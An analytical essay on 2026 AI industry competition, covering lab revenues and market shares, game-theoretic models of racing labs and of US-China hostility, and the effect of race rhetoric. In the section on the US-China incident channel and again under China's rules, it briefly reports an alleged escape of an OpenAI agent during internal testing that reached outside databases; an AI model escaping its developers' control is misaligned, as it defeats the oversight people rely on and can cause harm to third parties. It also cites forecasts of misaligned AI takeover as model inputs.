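Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI only one quarter earlier. The growth rates imply that Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second, while OpenAI's rose from about $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. The true gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

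OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of the same quarter of 2025, but its growth then stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

Google sells AI alongside advertising and cloud computing, so its market share is easier to compare than its revenue. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates what businesses spend on models through an API, which lets a company's own software use a model. SaaStr, a site about the software business, reproduces a survey of about 500 respondents on which models enterprises use and plan to keep using. For consumers, Fortune (2026) gives shares of the chatbot app market, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* gives shares of visits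 to chatbot websites.

| Measure | Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending through APIs | 2025 to September 2026 | 27% to 31% | 40% to 55% | 21% to 9% |
| Enterprises using each company's models | 2025 to March 2026 | 62% to 56% | 21% to 48% | 27% to 40% |
| Chatbot apps | January 2025 to January 2026 | 69% to 45% | not given | 15% to 25% |
| Chatbot web traffic | 2025 to 2026 | 78% to 54% | 1% to 8% | 7% to 27% |

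Google gained users on three of these measures while losing more than half its share of API spending.

A survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure for 2025. The 100 executives surveyed, all at very large companies, expected OpenAI to keep 53% in 2026 and Anthropic to reach 18%. Each firm has invested in the company its survey ranked first, a16z in OpenAI, as The Decoder points out, and Menlo in Anthropic.

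Revenue since then fits Menlo's picture better. OpenAI says businesses provide more than half of its revenue (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*), which would be somewhat over $5 billion in the third quarter. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) puts API sales at about 45% of Anthropic's revenue. At that share, API sales alone brought in about $7.6 billion.

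Among consumers, OpenAI may be much further ahead than web traffic suggests. Graphite, a research firm, counted sessions in apps as well as on websites and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)). That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 45% of the app market reported for January, so the consumer figures are less trustworthy than the revenue figures.

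### Why a lead might last

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI can speed up AI research. A developer with a better model could use it to build the next one sooner, then do the same with each new model. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share-sale filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic makes this loop the core of its business plan and claims that without the loop it will lose to its rivals.

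Gan's assumptions show how such a loop could turn a small lead into a large one. In that model, research is ten times as fast at the end of the critical period as at the start, for the same computing power. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months to get halfway from the starting capability to the final one, and three more to finish. A follower that stays exactly three months behind on the same path is at the start when the leader is about 4% of the way, and halfway when the leader finishes.

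Askell and colleagues thought very fast progress would probably widen the gaps between companies, and that a leader might use its advantage to undermine competitors. They also cite research suggesting that a race without a finishing line tends to leave one company dominant. That company could then take more care without losing its lead, and the dangerous stage would be the close race before that.

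There is little sign yet that any developer is pulling away. METR estimated that Anthropic's speed had doubled. If its rivals had not sped up, Anthropic would be gaining a month on them every month. But OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's in October, and the best open-weight models were about three months behind in early December. Most likely, the other developers are speeding up too. If every leading developer has the same loop, it makes them all faster but doesn't determine who wins.

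Scarce resources could also entrench a leader. Askell and colleagues note that a company that moves first can secure hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and chips promised to Anthropic are unavailable to anyone else. Revenue from a company's current model pays for the chips that train its next one. But any company with the money can secure chips this way, including Google, which designs its own and can afford them without being ahead in AI.

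Customers may find it hard to leave a supplier, because a business that builds its AI agents with one supplier's tools has to rebuild and retest them if it moves. In an August survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 52 of the 75 enterprises with OpenAI's agent tools used them as their main system for coordinating agents. Only 17 of the 45 with Anthropic's tools did the same. The sample is small, and choosing a main supplier isn't the same as being unable to leave it. But if the survey is right, the company with the most API revenue does not have the most committed customers.

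Consumers leave more easily. Rijo reports that more than half of new users of Anthropic's claude.ai had stopped using it after six months, although the share still using it rose from 25% to 45%.

Investors seem to expect a large reward. Rike and Buchanan reported a valuation of $1.4 trillion for Anthropic in the week before its shares began trading, about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If a mature company is worth 25 times its profit, Anthropic would have to earn $56 billion a year to justify that price. At a 30% profit margin, that would take about $187 billion in annual sales, slightly more than the $177 billion a year that Menlo Ventures estimates all businesses were spending on using AI in September.

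The market had grown more than fivefold in a year, and if it grew fivefold again, Anthropic would need only about a fifth of it to justify the valuation. The valuation therefore shows that investors expect a very large market, but it is much weaker evidence of how many companies they expect to share it.

### Why it might not

Many customers already buy from more than one developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must have paid both, which is at least half of the businesses that bought AI. A company with two suppliers can move work from one to the other without a new contract. Just 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and such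 large buyers have good reason to compare models.

Prices are falling quickly. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month. Using Menlo's data, 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that open-weight models cost about a third of what they did a year earlier, at $0.13 per million tokens compared with about $0.70 for closed models. When competitors undercut one another, customers get part of the reward that would otherwise go to the winner. But a company may also cut prices to win that reward, accepting thin margins now because it expects customers to stay when prices recover. Dina lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's growth in the third quarter.

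Early leaders have lost their position before. OpenAI had half of enterprise spending on models in 2023 and 34% in 2024, according to a Menlo report quoted by Willison (2024). By the middle of 2025, Anthropic led OpenAI by 32% to 25% (heise online's *Changing of the guard*). Some businesses had moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet simply because the newer model was better. In August 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) described a shift back towards OpenAI.

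Menlo's figures can also support the opposite conclusion. The leader in API spending has changed only once in three years, and Anthropic's share has grown in every survey since 2023. That might be the start of lasting dominance, or Anthropic may simply have had the best model for programming while programming was the main use.

New competitors can still break in. Musk's xAI, which Kharazian lists as SpaceXAI, had 6.3% of Ramp's businesses as customers in October, up by more than half in a month. Kharazian expects a three-way race that pushes prices down further. Fortune reports that the app for xAI's chatbot, Grok, grew from 1.6% of the market to 15.2% in the year to January. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers have the advantages of learning from the leader's research and knowing more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Some economists think these advantages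 usually outweigh those of being first.

Businesses pay heavily for the best model available. The three leading developers' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. Open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens but received only 4% of the spending on models. But Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo whom 岳 quotes, expects no company's lead to be permanent, because new models keep appearing. So developers have to compete for this spending again with each release.

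A temporary prize is much smaller than a lasting one. If a month's delay cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's sales, it would lose about $0.6 billion. If the delay cost it a tenth of its business for good, it would lose about $140 billion at its November valuation. A company that believes in the research loop will fear the larger loss, even though delays so far have mostly caused the smaller one.

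### Gan's model of a race with three labs

Gan models a single race among three labs for a lasting prize. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research throughout the race. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize, which is worth three times as much as each lab would be worth without it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

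In the model, the racing labs finish in 18 months, and a common rule that maximised their joint value would extend this to 69 months. The extra time would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% because safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the labs would take 30 months and the risk would still be 47%.

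The labs race so fast because each gains by finishing a month sooner. Receiving its money earlier is worth 0.25% of the money's value, and better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. The lab weighs this gain against the extra danger, but its haste alone adds only a third as much danger as all three labs hurrying together, and it ignores the harm to the other two. It therefore keeps speeding up until a month saved by all three would add 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points to the total hazard, the sum of the monthly risks.

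If all three labs follow a common rule, they finish together, so speeding up doesn't improve any lab's odds of arriving first. The only gain from speed is the 0.25%, and the labs count all the hazard they create for one another. They stop speeding up when saving another month would add 0.25 percentage points of hazard.

### Is the prize or the shared danger to blame?

The labs thus have two reasons to go faster than the rule would allow. They are competing for the prize, and each ignores the danger it adds for the others. Gan removes these reasons one at a time.

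| Case | Hazard the labs accept to save a month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

The risk is 75% when labs race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The gap comes from the contest and from labs disregarding part of the danger they add. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that disregards two thirds of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times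 as large, including the gain from better odds of winning. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. Disregard for the other labs then accounts for more than half of the gap.

This evidence gives some support to both sides of the dispute over Dafoe's account. Competition for the prize causes much of the harm, as Dafoe expects, but it would cause far less if each lab took into account all the danger created by its own speed. Gan's calculation also understates external harm, because it includes only the labs' losses. Including the public's losses would justify going even slower, but competition between labs would not cause any of that additional gap between their speed and the justified speed.

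If Gan's labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace, because publication would remove both causes of their faster pace. A discovery at one lab would advance the others equally, so each lab would have a one-in-three chance of the prize however hard it worked, which would flatten Dafoe's slope. Each lab's research would also advance the shared frontier, so it would add to speed and danger in the same proportion as the industry's research as a whole.

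The result depends on labs publishing immediately. With Gan's value of κ, a lab that published after three months would keep a three-month head start, which would improve its odds against each rival by about 25%.

### How far to trust the calibration

The 18 months are an assumption that Gan takes, along with the three companies and the 75% risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses the value of κ that makes them pick that share. To race at that speed, labs would have to accept 8.3 points of hazard. Delay and disregard for the other labs account for only 0.75 of those points, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest. If real developers hurry because they need revenue, fear China or enjoy being first, this method would count those motives as competition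 for the prize.

Gan acknowledges that the fit works this way, and that it determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's value. A large prize that depends weakly on speed gives the same result as a smaller prize that depends on it strongly. Market evidence can't yet be used to distinguish these two cases, because it comes from a period of temporary leads.

The race depends heavily on κ. If κ is half the fitted value, the labs put 8% of their computing power into research, take 29 months to finish and face a 49% risk. If it is twice the fitted value, they put in 95%, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% risk.

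The assumed danger matters even more. Gan takes the 25% case from forecasters' estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, which is a different event from a catastrophe during one fast race. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because each lab's disregard for the others is enough to make them race faster than Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't cover a race at full speed, so the right figure for the model is probably higher. But if the survey figures are used unchanged, the model gives no reason to attribute the assumed speed to the contest.

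The 69-month figure is no more reliable. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, and the labs still finish only because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, an almost 3,000-fold increase over 69 months. Investors would hardly pay for that growth if the labs had nearly stopped improving their models. Gan also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, though Anthropic and OpenAI together took in almost $27 billion in one quarter.

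In every version that Gan reports, labs move faster than they would under a common rule, and the race is more dangerous when speed counts for more. The comparison is still useful for showing the direction of these effects, but it can't show that real developers are moving nearly four times too fast.

The industry partly meets the condition that the winner takes most of the reward. According to spending data, three companies receive most of the money, and businesses strongly favour the best models. But half of the AI buyers in Ramp's data pay both leading suppliers, prices are falling, and OpenAI lost an early lead among businesses within about two years. A lasting reward depends mainly on AI-accelerated research, which hasn't yet opened a gap between the leaders. Because they are close together, even a temporary reward puts them on the steep part of Dafoe's curve.

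## How hostile is the rivalry between the United States and China?

Enmity, the 2013 model's measure of hostility on a scale from 0 to 1, determines how much risk of disaster a government would accept to avoid losing. Suppose the American government is sure that China will win unless it deploys an untested system, which will either win the race or cause a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, it would deploy the system if the chance of disaster were below 90%, but at 0.1, only if the chance were below 10%.

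A government with an enmity near 1 would not sell its rival anything useful for building AI, at any price. It would refuse to share safety methods, deploy military AI before it finished testing, and drop any safeguard that slowed it down. Governments that are only mildly hostile also restrict exports and talk about winning, so those habits alone are weak evidence of high enmity. The sacrifices each government makes to stay ahead, and what it lets the other have, are better evidence.

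### Chips

The American controls on chip exports are the clearest sign of hostility, because they reduce American companies' sales. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new controls also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

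But the United States sells China some AI chips. By the time the two leaders met in Beijing in May, it had eased its controls on Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, while withholding the best chips and the most advanced machines for making them. China had suspended its own export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November (DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). Each government was therefore letting the other buy something useful for building AI, which is evidence against an enmity near 1.

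China has not bought many H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks on AI, described a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies try to build their own chips. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting weaker hardware now so that it can be independent later, which is more consistent with a long rivalry than with a short, desperate race.

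Smuggling suggests that some buyers still want more chips than the controls allow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Smugglers may only be after a profit, so their trade is poor evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but it gives American officials a reason to tighten the rules further.

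American officials come closest to high enmity when they discuss safeguards at home. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent argues that keeping American developers ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. On this view, a safeguard is acceptable only if it slows developers little or not at all. Neither man has said how much risk he would accept to stay ahead, so we can't tell from their remarks whether enmity is 0.4 or 0.9.

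### What the two governments have agreed

The May summit between Trump and Xi did not address the hardest subjects. The two leaders created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", which does not cover advanced chips, AI, military technology or export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the board a management device rather than a strategic settlement.

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that in September the governments held their first dialogue on AI under the system they already used for trade talks. Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Both sides left chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

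Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

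An incident channel could be useful even to governments that distrust each other. A government that found one of OpenAI's escaped agents in its databases, as California alleges has happened, might take it for an American attack, and a prompt warning could prevent a dangerous response. But the government sending the warning would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of an AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

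Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be stronger evidence of low enmity than the channel, because better testing would help the rival deploy its systems with confidence. The governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He has described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major" operations. The second version would leave a great deal of automated targeting and surveillance untouched. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, made a narrower agreement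 in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

All this happened in a year of unusually warm relations. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." The friendliness depends heavily on the two men, so a developer planning several years ahead can't count on it lasting.

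On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will pursue it through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so the compact could in principle cover every frontier developer. For now it is only a proposal, and Trump's reluctance to add safeguards suggests he would resist binding terms.

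None of these agreements requires either country to slow down. They are good evidence that both governments see some disasters as worse than losing and will take steps that involve little sacrifice to avoid them, but much weaker evidence that either would give up part of a lead.

### China's rules and its open models

China regulates AI in ways that slow its own companies a little. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A government that cared only about winning would not impose that delay. But the rules deal largely with what a chatbot may say, including about politics, and they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. They would not cover an escape like the one at OpenAI, which happened during internal testing.

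Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed an international set in Seoul in May 2024. In December of that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set covering safety testing and transparency. Their practices can fall well short of these commitments. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's risky hacking and biology tasks.

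Scientists from the two countries agree more than their governments do. Since 2023 leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they called for red lines, including a ban on AI copying or improving itself without human approval. These meetings give each side a better idea of what the other's experts fear, though the scientists can't commit their governments to anything.

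China's openly released models are mixed evidence of how hostile the rivalry is. When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, American companies can download them and study the design. A government that saw American progress as close to a disaster would probably forbid this. But open release also benefits China, because a widely used model gives its country influence. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes how Beijing uses open-source AI to court other countries. This suggests that China's government is competing for users as well as for the most powerful system, and both countries can do well in a competition for users.

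### A race between a leader and a laggard

In two formal models of races between states, hostility is most dangerous when combined with other factors. The 2022 draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, can see the other's level, and has a small chance of moving up in each round. At level 3, the technology works perfectly and safely. Below level 3, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

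If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity. The draft assumes that *e* is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose both states are at level 2, and each attempt with the weaker version has a 14% chance of ending the race, made up of a 13% chance of victory and a 1% chance of disaster. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −*e*/2. A state that makes one attempt has a 14% chance of escaping that expected loss and a 1% chance of losing 1. The attempt is worthwhile if

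0.14 × *e*/2 > 0.01, or *e* > 0.14.

Suppose one state, the laggard, is still at level 1. The weaker version is the most powerful one it can build, and it understands that version less well, so each attempt has an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of victory. An attempt that ends the race therefore ends it in disaster 79% of the time. But if the laggard waits, the leader will almost certainly win, so the laggard makes an attempt if its enmity is above about 0.79. The table gives the risk that the race ends in disaster if each state has a 1% chance of moving up a level in each round.

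| Enmity | Both states at level 2 | One state a level behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 41% |

The race is most dangerous when the two states are very hostile to each other and the one behind is too far back to win safely but close enough to win by taking risks. If it has no real chance of winning, it gives up, and if it catches up, it can be more careful.

China looks something like the capable laggard, since its best models are months rather than years behind. Export controls could make the race safer if they left China too far behind to gamble, but they could make a hostile China more reckless if they kept it only slightly behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow such gaps, and think that reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may work better. In their model, lower enmity never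 raises the lowest risk the two states can settle on.

Safety research is less reliable. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, where one state is behind, both states deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, and neither does if the risk is above about 20%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy and make a disaster more likely overall. This is a limited reason for caution about exchanging testing methods. Very hostile states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, in which case safer technology helps. Testing can also reveal dangers that a government hadn't noticed, a benefit the model leaves out because its states already know the risks.

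### A choice between two speeds

In the model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. The table gives their expected payoffs when *A* is 10, *B* is 4, *x* is 30% and *c* is 2.

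| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 7, 7 | 3.8, 6.2 |
| Country accelerates | 6.2, 3.8 | 5, 5 |

Accelerating improves a country's odds by 20 percentage points whatever its rival does. Being first is worth 6 more than being second, so the improvement is worth 1.2. In general it is worth

*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If *c* is less than *G*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is greater, as in the table, both can settle at the baseline pace, but they can also get stuck accelerating. A country that expects its rival to accelerate has nothing to gain by holding back, because it will suffer the shared harm anyway.

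The same numbers determine how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. A country avoids the shared harm *c* only if its rival also holds back. If it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is *p*, it should keep to the baseline when *pc* is greater than *G*. This requires *p* to be above 60% when *c* is 2, but only above 20% when *c* is 6. Fear of disaster therefore reduces the trust that two rivals need, but they always need some.

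Hostility lowers *B*, the benefit a country gets from its rival's AGI. If that benefit were 0, *G* would rise from 1.2 to 2, enough to make restraint pointless at a shared cost of 2. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country always gains something, because it can adopt the technology later. They also cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the best models and China more about spreading their use. If so, each country minds the other's success less than the word "race" implies.

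In a version with many rounds, AGI has a probability *r* of arriving in each one, and until then the countries earn something from ordinary progress. Suppose careful development earns *K* a round when both countries are careful, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If both have to commit to one pace for the whole race, they can sustain restraint when

*K* − *F* > (*G* − *c*) × *r*/(1 − *r*).

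If *G* is larger than *c*, careful development has to bring greater benefits in the meantime to make up for the lost chance of being first. The benefits needed are nine times as large when *r* is 50% as when it is 10%. Restraint is therefore easiest to arrange while AGI seems distant, and an agreement that holds today may fail as AGI approaches. Countries that can change pace can also deter each other by threatening to accelerate, but only if they can detect cheating. Neither the incident channel nor the dialogue provides a way to detect it.

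The race RAND describes is most dangerous when being first is worth a great deal, accelerating greatly improves a country's odds of being first, and each country expects the other to accelerate. All three conditions could hold even if the two governments were only moderately hostile to each other.

### Does the hostility reach the companies?

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their companies do. The US government has several ways to pass its hostility toward China on to companies, but most look weak. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million is about 1% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Military work may also bring a company political favour, but commercial customers put much more pressure on companies to release models quickly.

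Subsidies mostly go to chipmakers. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build factories in the United States and bars those companies from building new factories in China for the most advanced chips. China's government also invests heavily in its own chip industry. More chips let an AI developer move faster, but they also let it do more safety testing, so a subsidy for chips doesn't by itself favour haste.

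The rivalry could more plausibly lower safety standards by weakening regulation. If fear of China keeps the federal government from setting safety requirements, careful developers lose the protection that a common rule would give them against hasty competitors. Companies would still have ordinary commercial incentives to rush, so nobody would have to order them to. The effect is hard to measure, since Congress might have failed to pass a law anyway, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws despite the rivalry.

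A developer may also believe that slowing down helps China, and this belief could affect its decisions even without government pressure. The belief is more plausible when applied to the American industry as a whole than to one company. If Anthropic delayed a model by two months, OpenAI and Google would probably benefit long before any Chinese developer did. The three leading American companies would also still be racing one another if every Chinese company stopped work.

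American chip controls affect Chinese companies directly and could lead them to test their models less, even without any order from Beijing. A developer with too few chips has to choose between training its next model and testing its last one, and one that is behind may find testing easier to cut.

Relations among the American developers can be worse than relations between the two governments. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, and his company xAI sued it in 2025, alleging that it stole trade secrets. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about its direction. People who think a competitor is careless may see its victory as a disaster whatever its nationality, and these companies are close enough that a few weeks' haste could change which one leads. But lawsuits and insults are poor measures of hostility, since companies also sue over money, and competitors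 can have shared interests. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic.

The industry only partly meets the condition of hostile rivals. Export controls and Trump's reluctance to add safeguards are evidence of serious rivalry between the two governments, but their chip sales and their agreements on incidents and military AI suggest an enmity well below 1. That judgement is based largely on official statements, and neither government has yet had to choose between safety and its position in the race. The evidence that this hostility makes companies less careful is even weaker, except where the hostility has helped prevent federal rules.

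## Does talk of a race help to cause one?

People who call AI development a race may be describing the competition, arguing for haste or lighter rules, or warning that rivals won't hold back. One slogan can do all three. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. The post described the stakes, gave a reason not to slow down, and gave the Chinese government grounds to think that the US government wouldn't slow down.

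A description of a race can be true without justifying haste, since two companies may be equally advanced and still have time to test their models. A warning that rivals will race can come true because people believe it.

### When belief decides the outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, each company scored one point more by rushing, whatever its rival did, so its beliefs about its rival did not affect its best choice. If each company instead prefers to be careful when the other is careful too, game theorists call the situation an assurance game. The table shows one example, with company A's payoff first.

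| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B being careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A should therefore be careful only if

4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3.

If each company puts *p* at 75%, being careful is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so both are careful and get 4. Suppose a speech then persuades each of them that the other is only 60% likely to hold back. Being careful is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2. The technology and the market haven't changed, yet each company now has evidence that the speech was right. A doesn't have to believe the speech for this to happen. If it thinks B believed it, it will expect B to race.

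Talk has this effect only when it moves *p* across the threshold. A company that already puts *p* at 30% will race whether or not it hears more talk of a race. The threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If one company racing is enough to undo the benefit of the others' restraint, and each rival decides independently, a company must think each rival at least 82% likely to be careful when it has two rivals, and at least 95% likely when it has eight.

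Talk can also change the payoffs. If A starts to see B's victory as a disaster, its payoff for being careful alone might fall from 0 to −2. A would then have to be 80% sure that B will be careful, up from 67%, before being careful itself. If A decides that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, it will race whatever it expects B to do. Persuading both companies that the winner takes everything can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

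When the risk of disaster is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as they are in the assurance game. People disagree about whether the real industry is in that position. In August 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote, "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". He thought the danger was already great enough for one lab to stop alone, and that each lab that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thought the leading American companies felt locked into a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. Mowshowitz, who quotes both men in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wasn't ready to agree with Irving but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

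Irving and Hammond could both be right, because Hammond describes how companies see their position. A company that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will race without finding out what its rivals intend.

### The case against race rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. A race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and makes conflict more likely. The narrative can do similar damage before any race exists, because people who think they are racing act as if they are. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh ask researchers to respond, and look for ways of talking about AI that would encourage collaboration.

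Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announced goal of global leadership. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats their warning but adds that in practice a race had "long since established itself". If so, it was already too late to prevent a race from starting by changing the rhetoric.

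Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

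### What developers and officials have said

Much of the record comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his argument. But anyone can check the public statements it collects. The table gives a selection.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
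| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Restricting facial recognition would put America behind China | Fewer restrictions |
| 2023 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A larger military budget for AI |
| 2024 | A campaign website funded by a16z | California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests |
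| January 2025 | David Sacks, White House | DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the race was very competitive | Support for Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's AI order |

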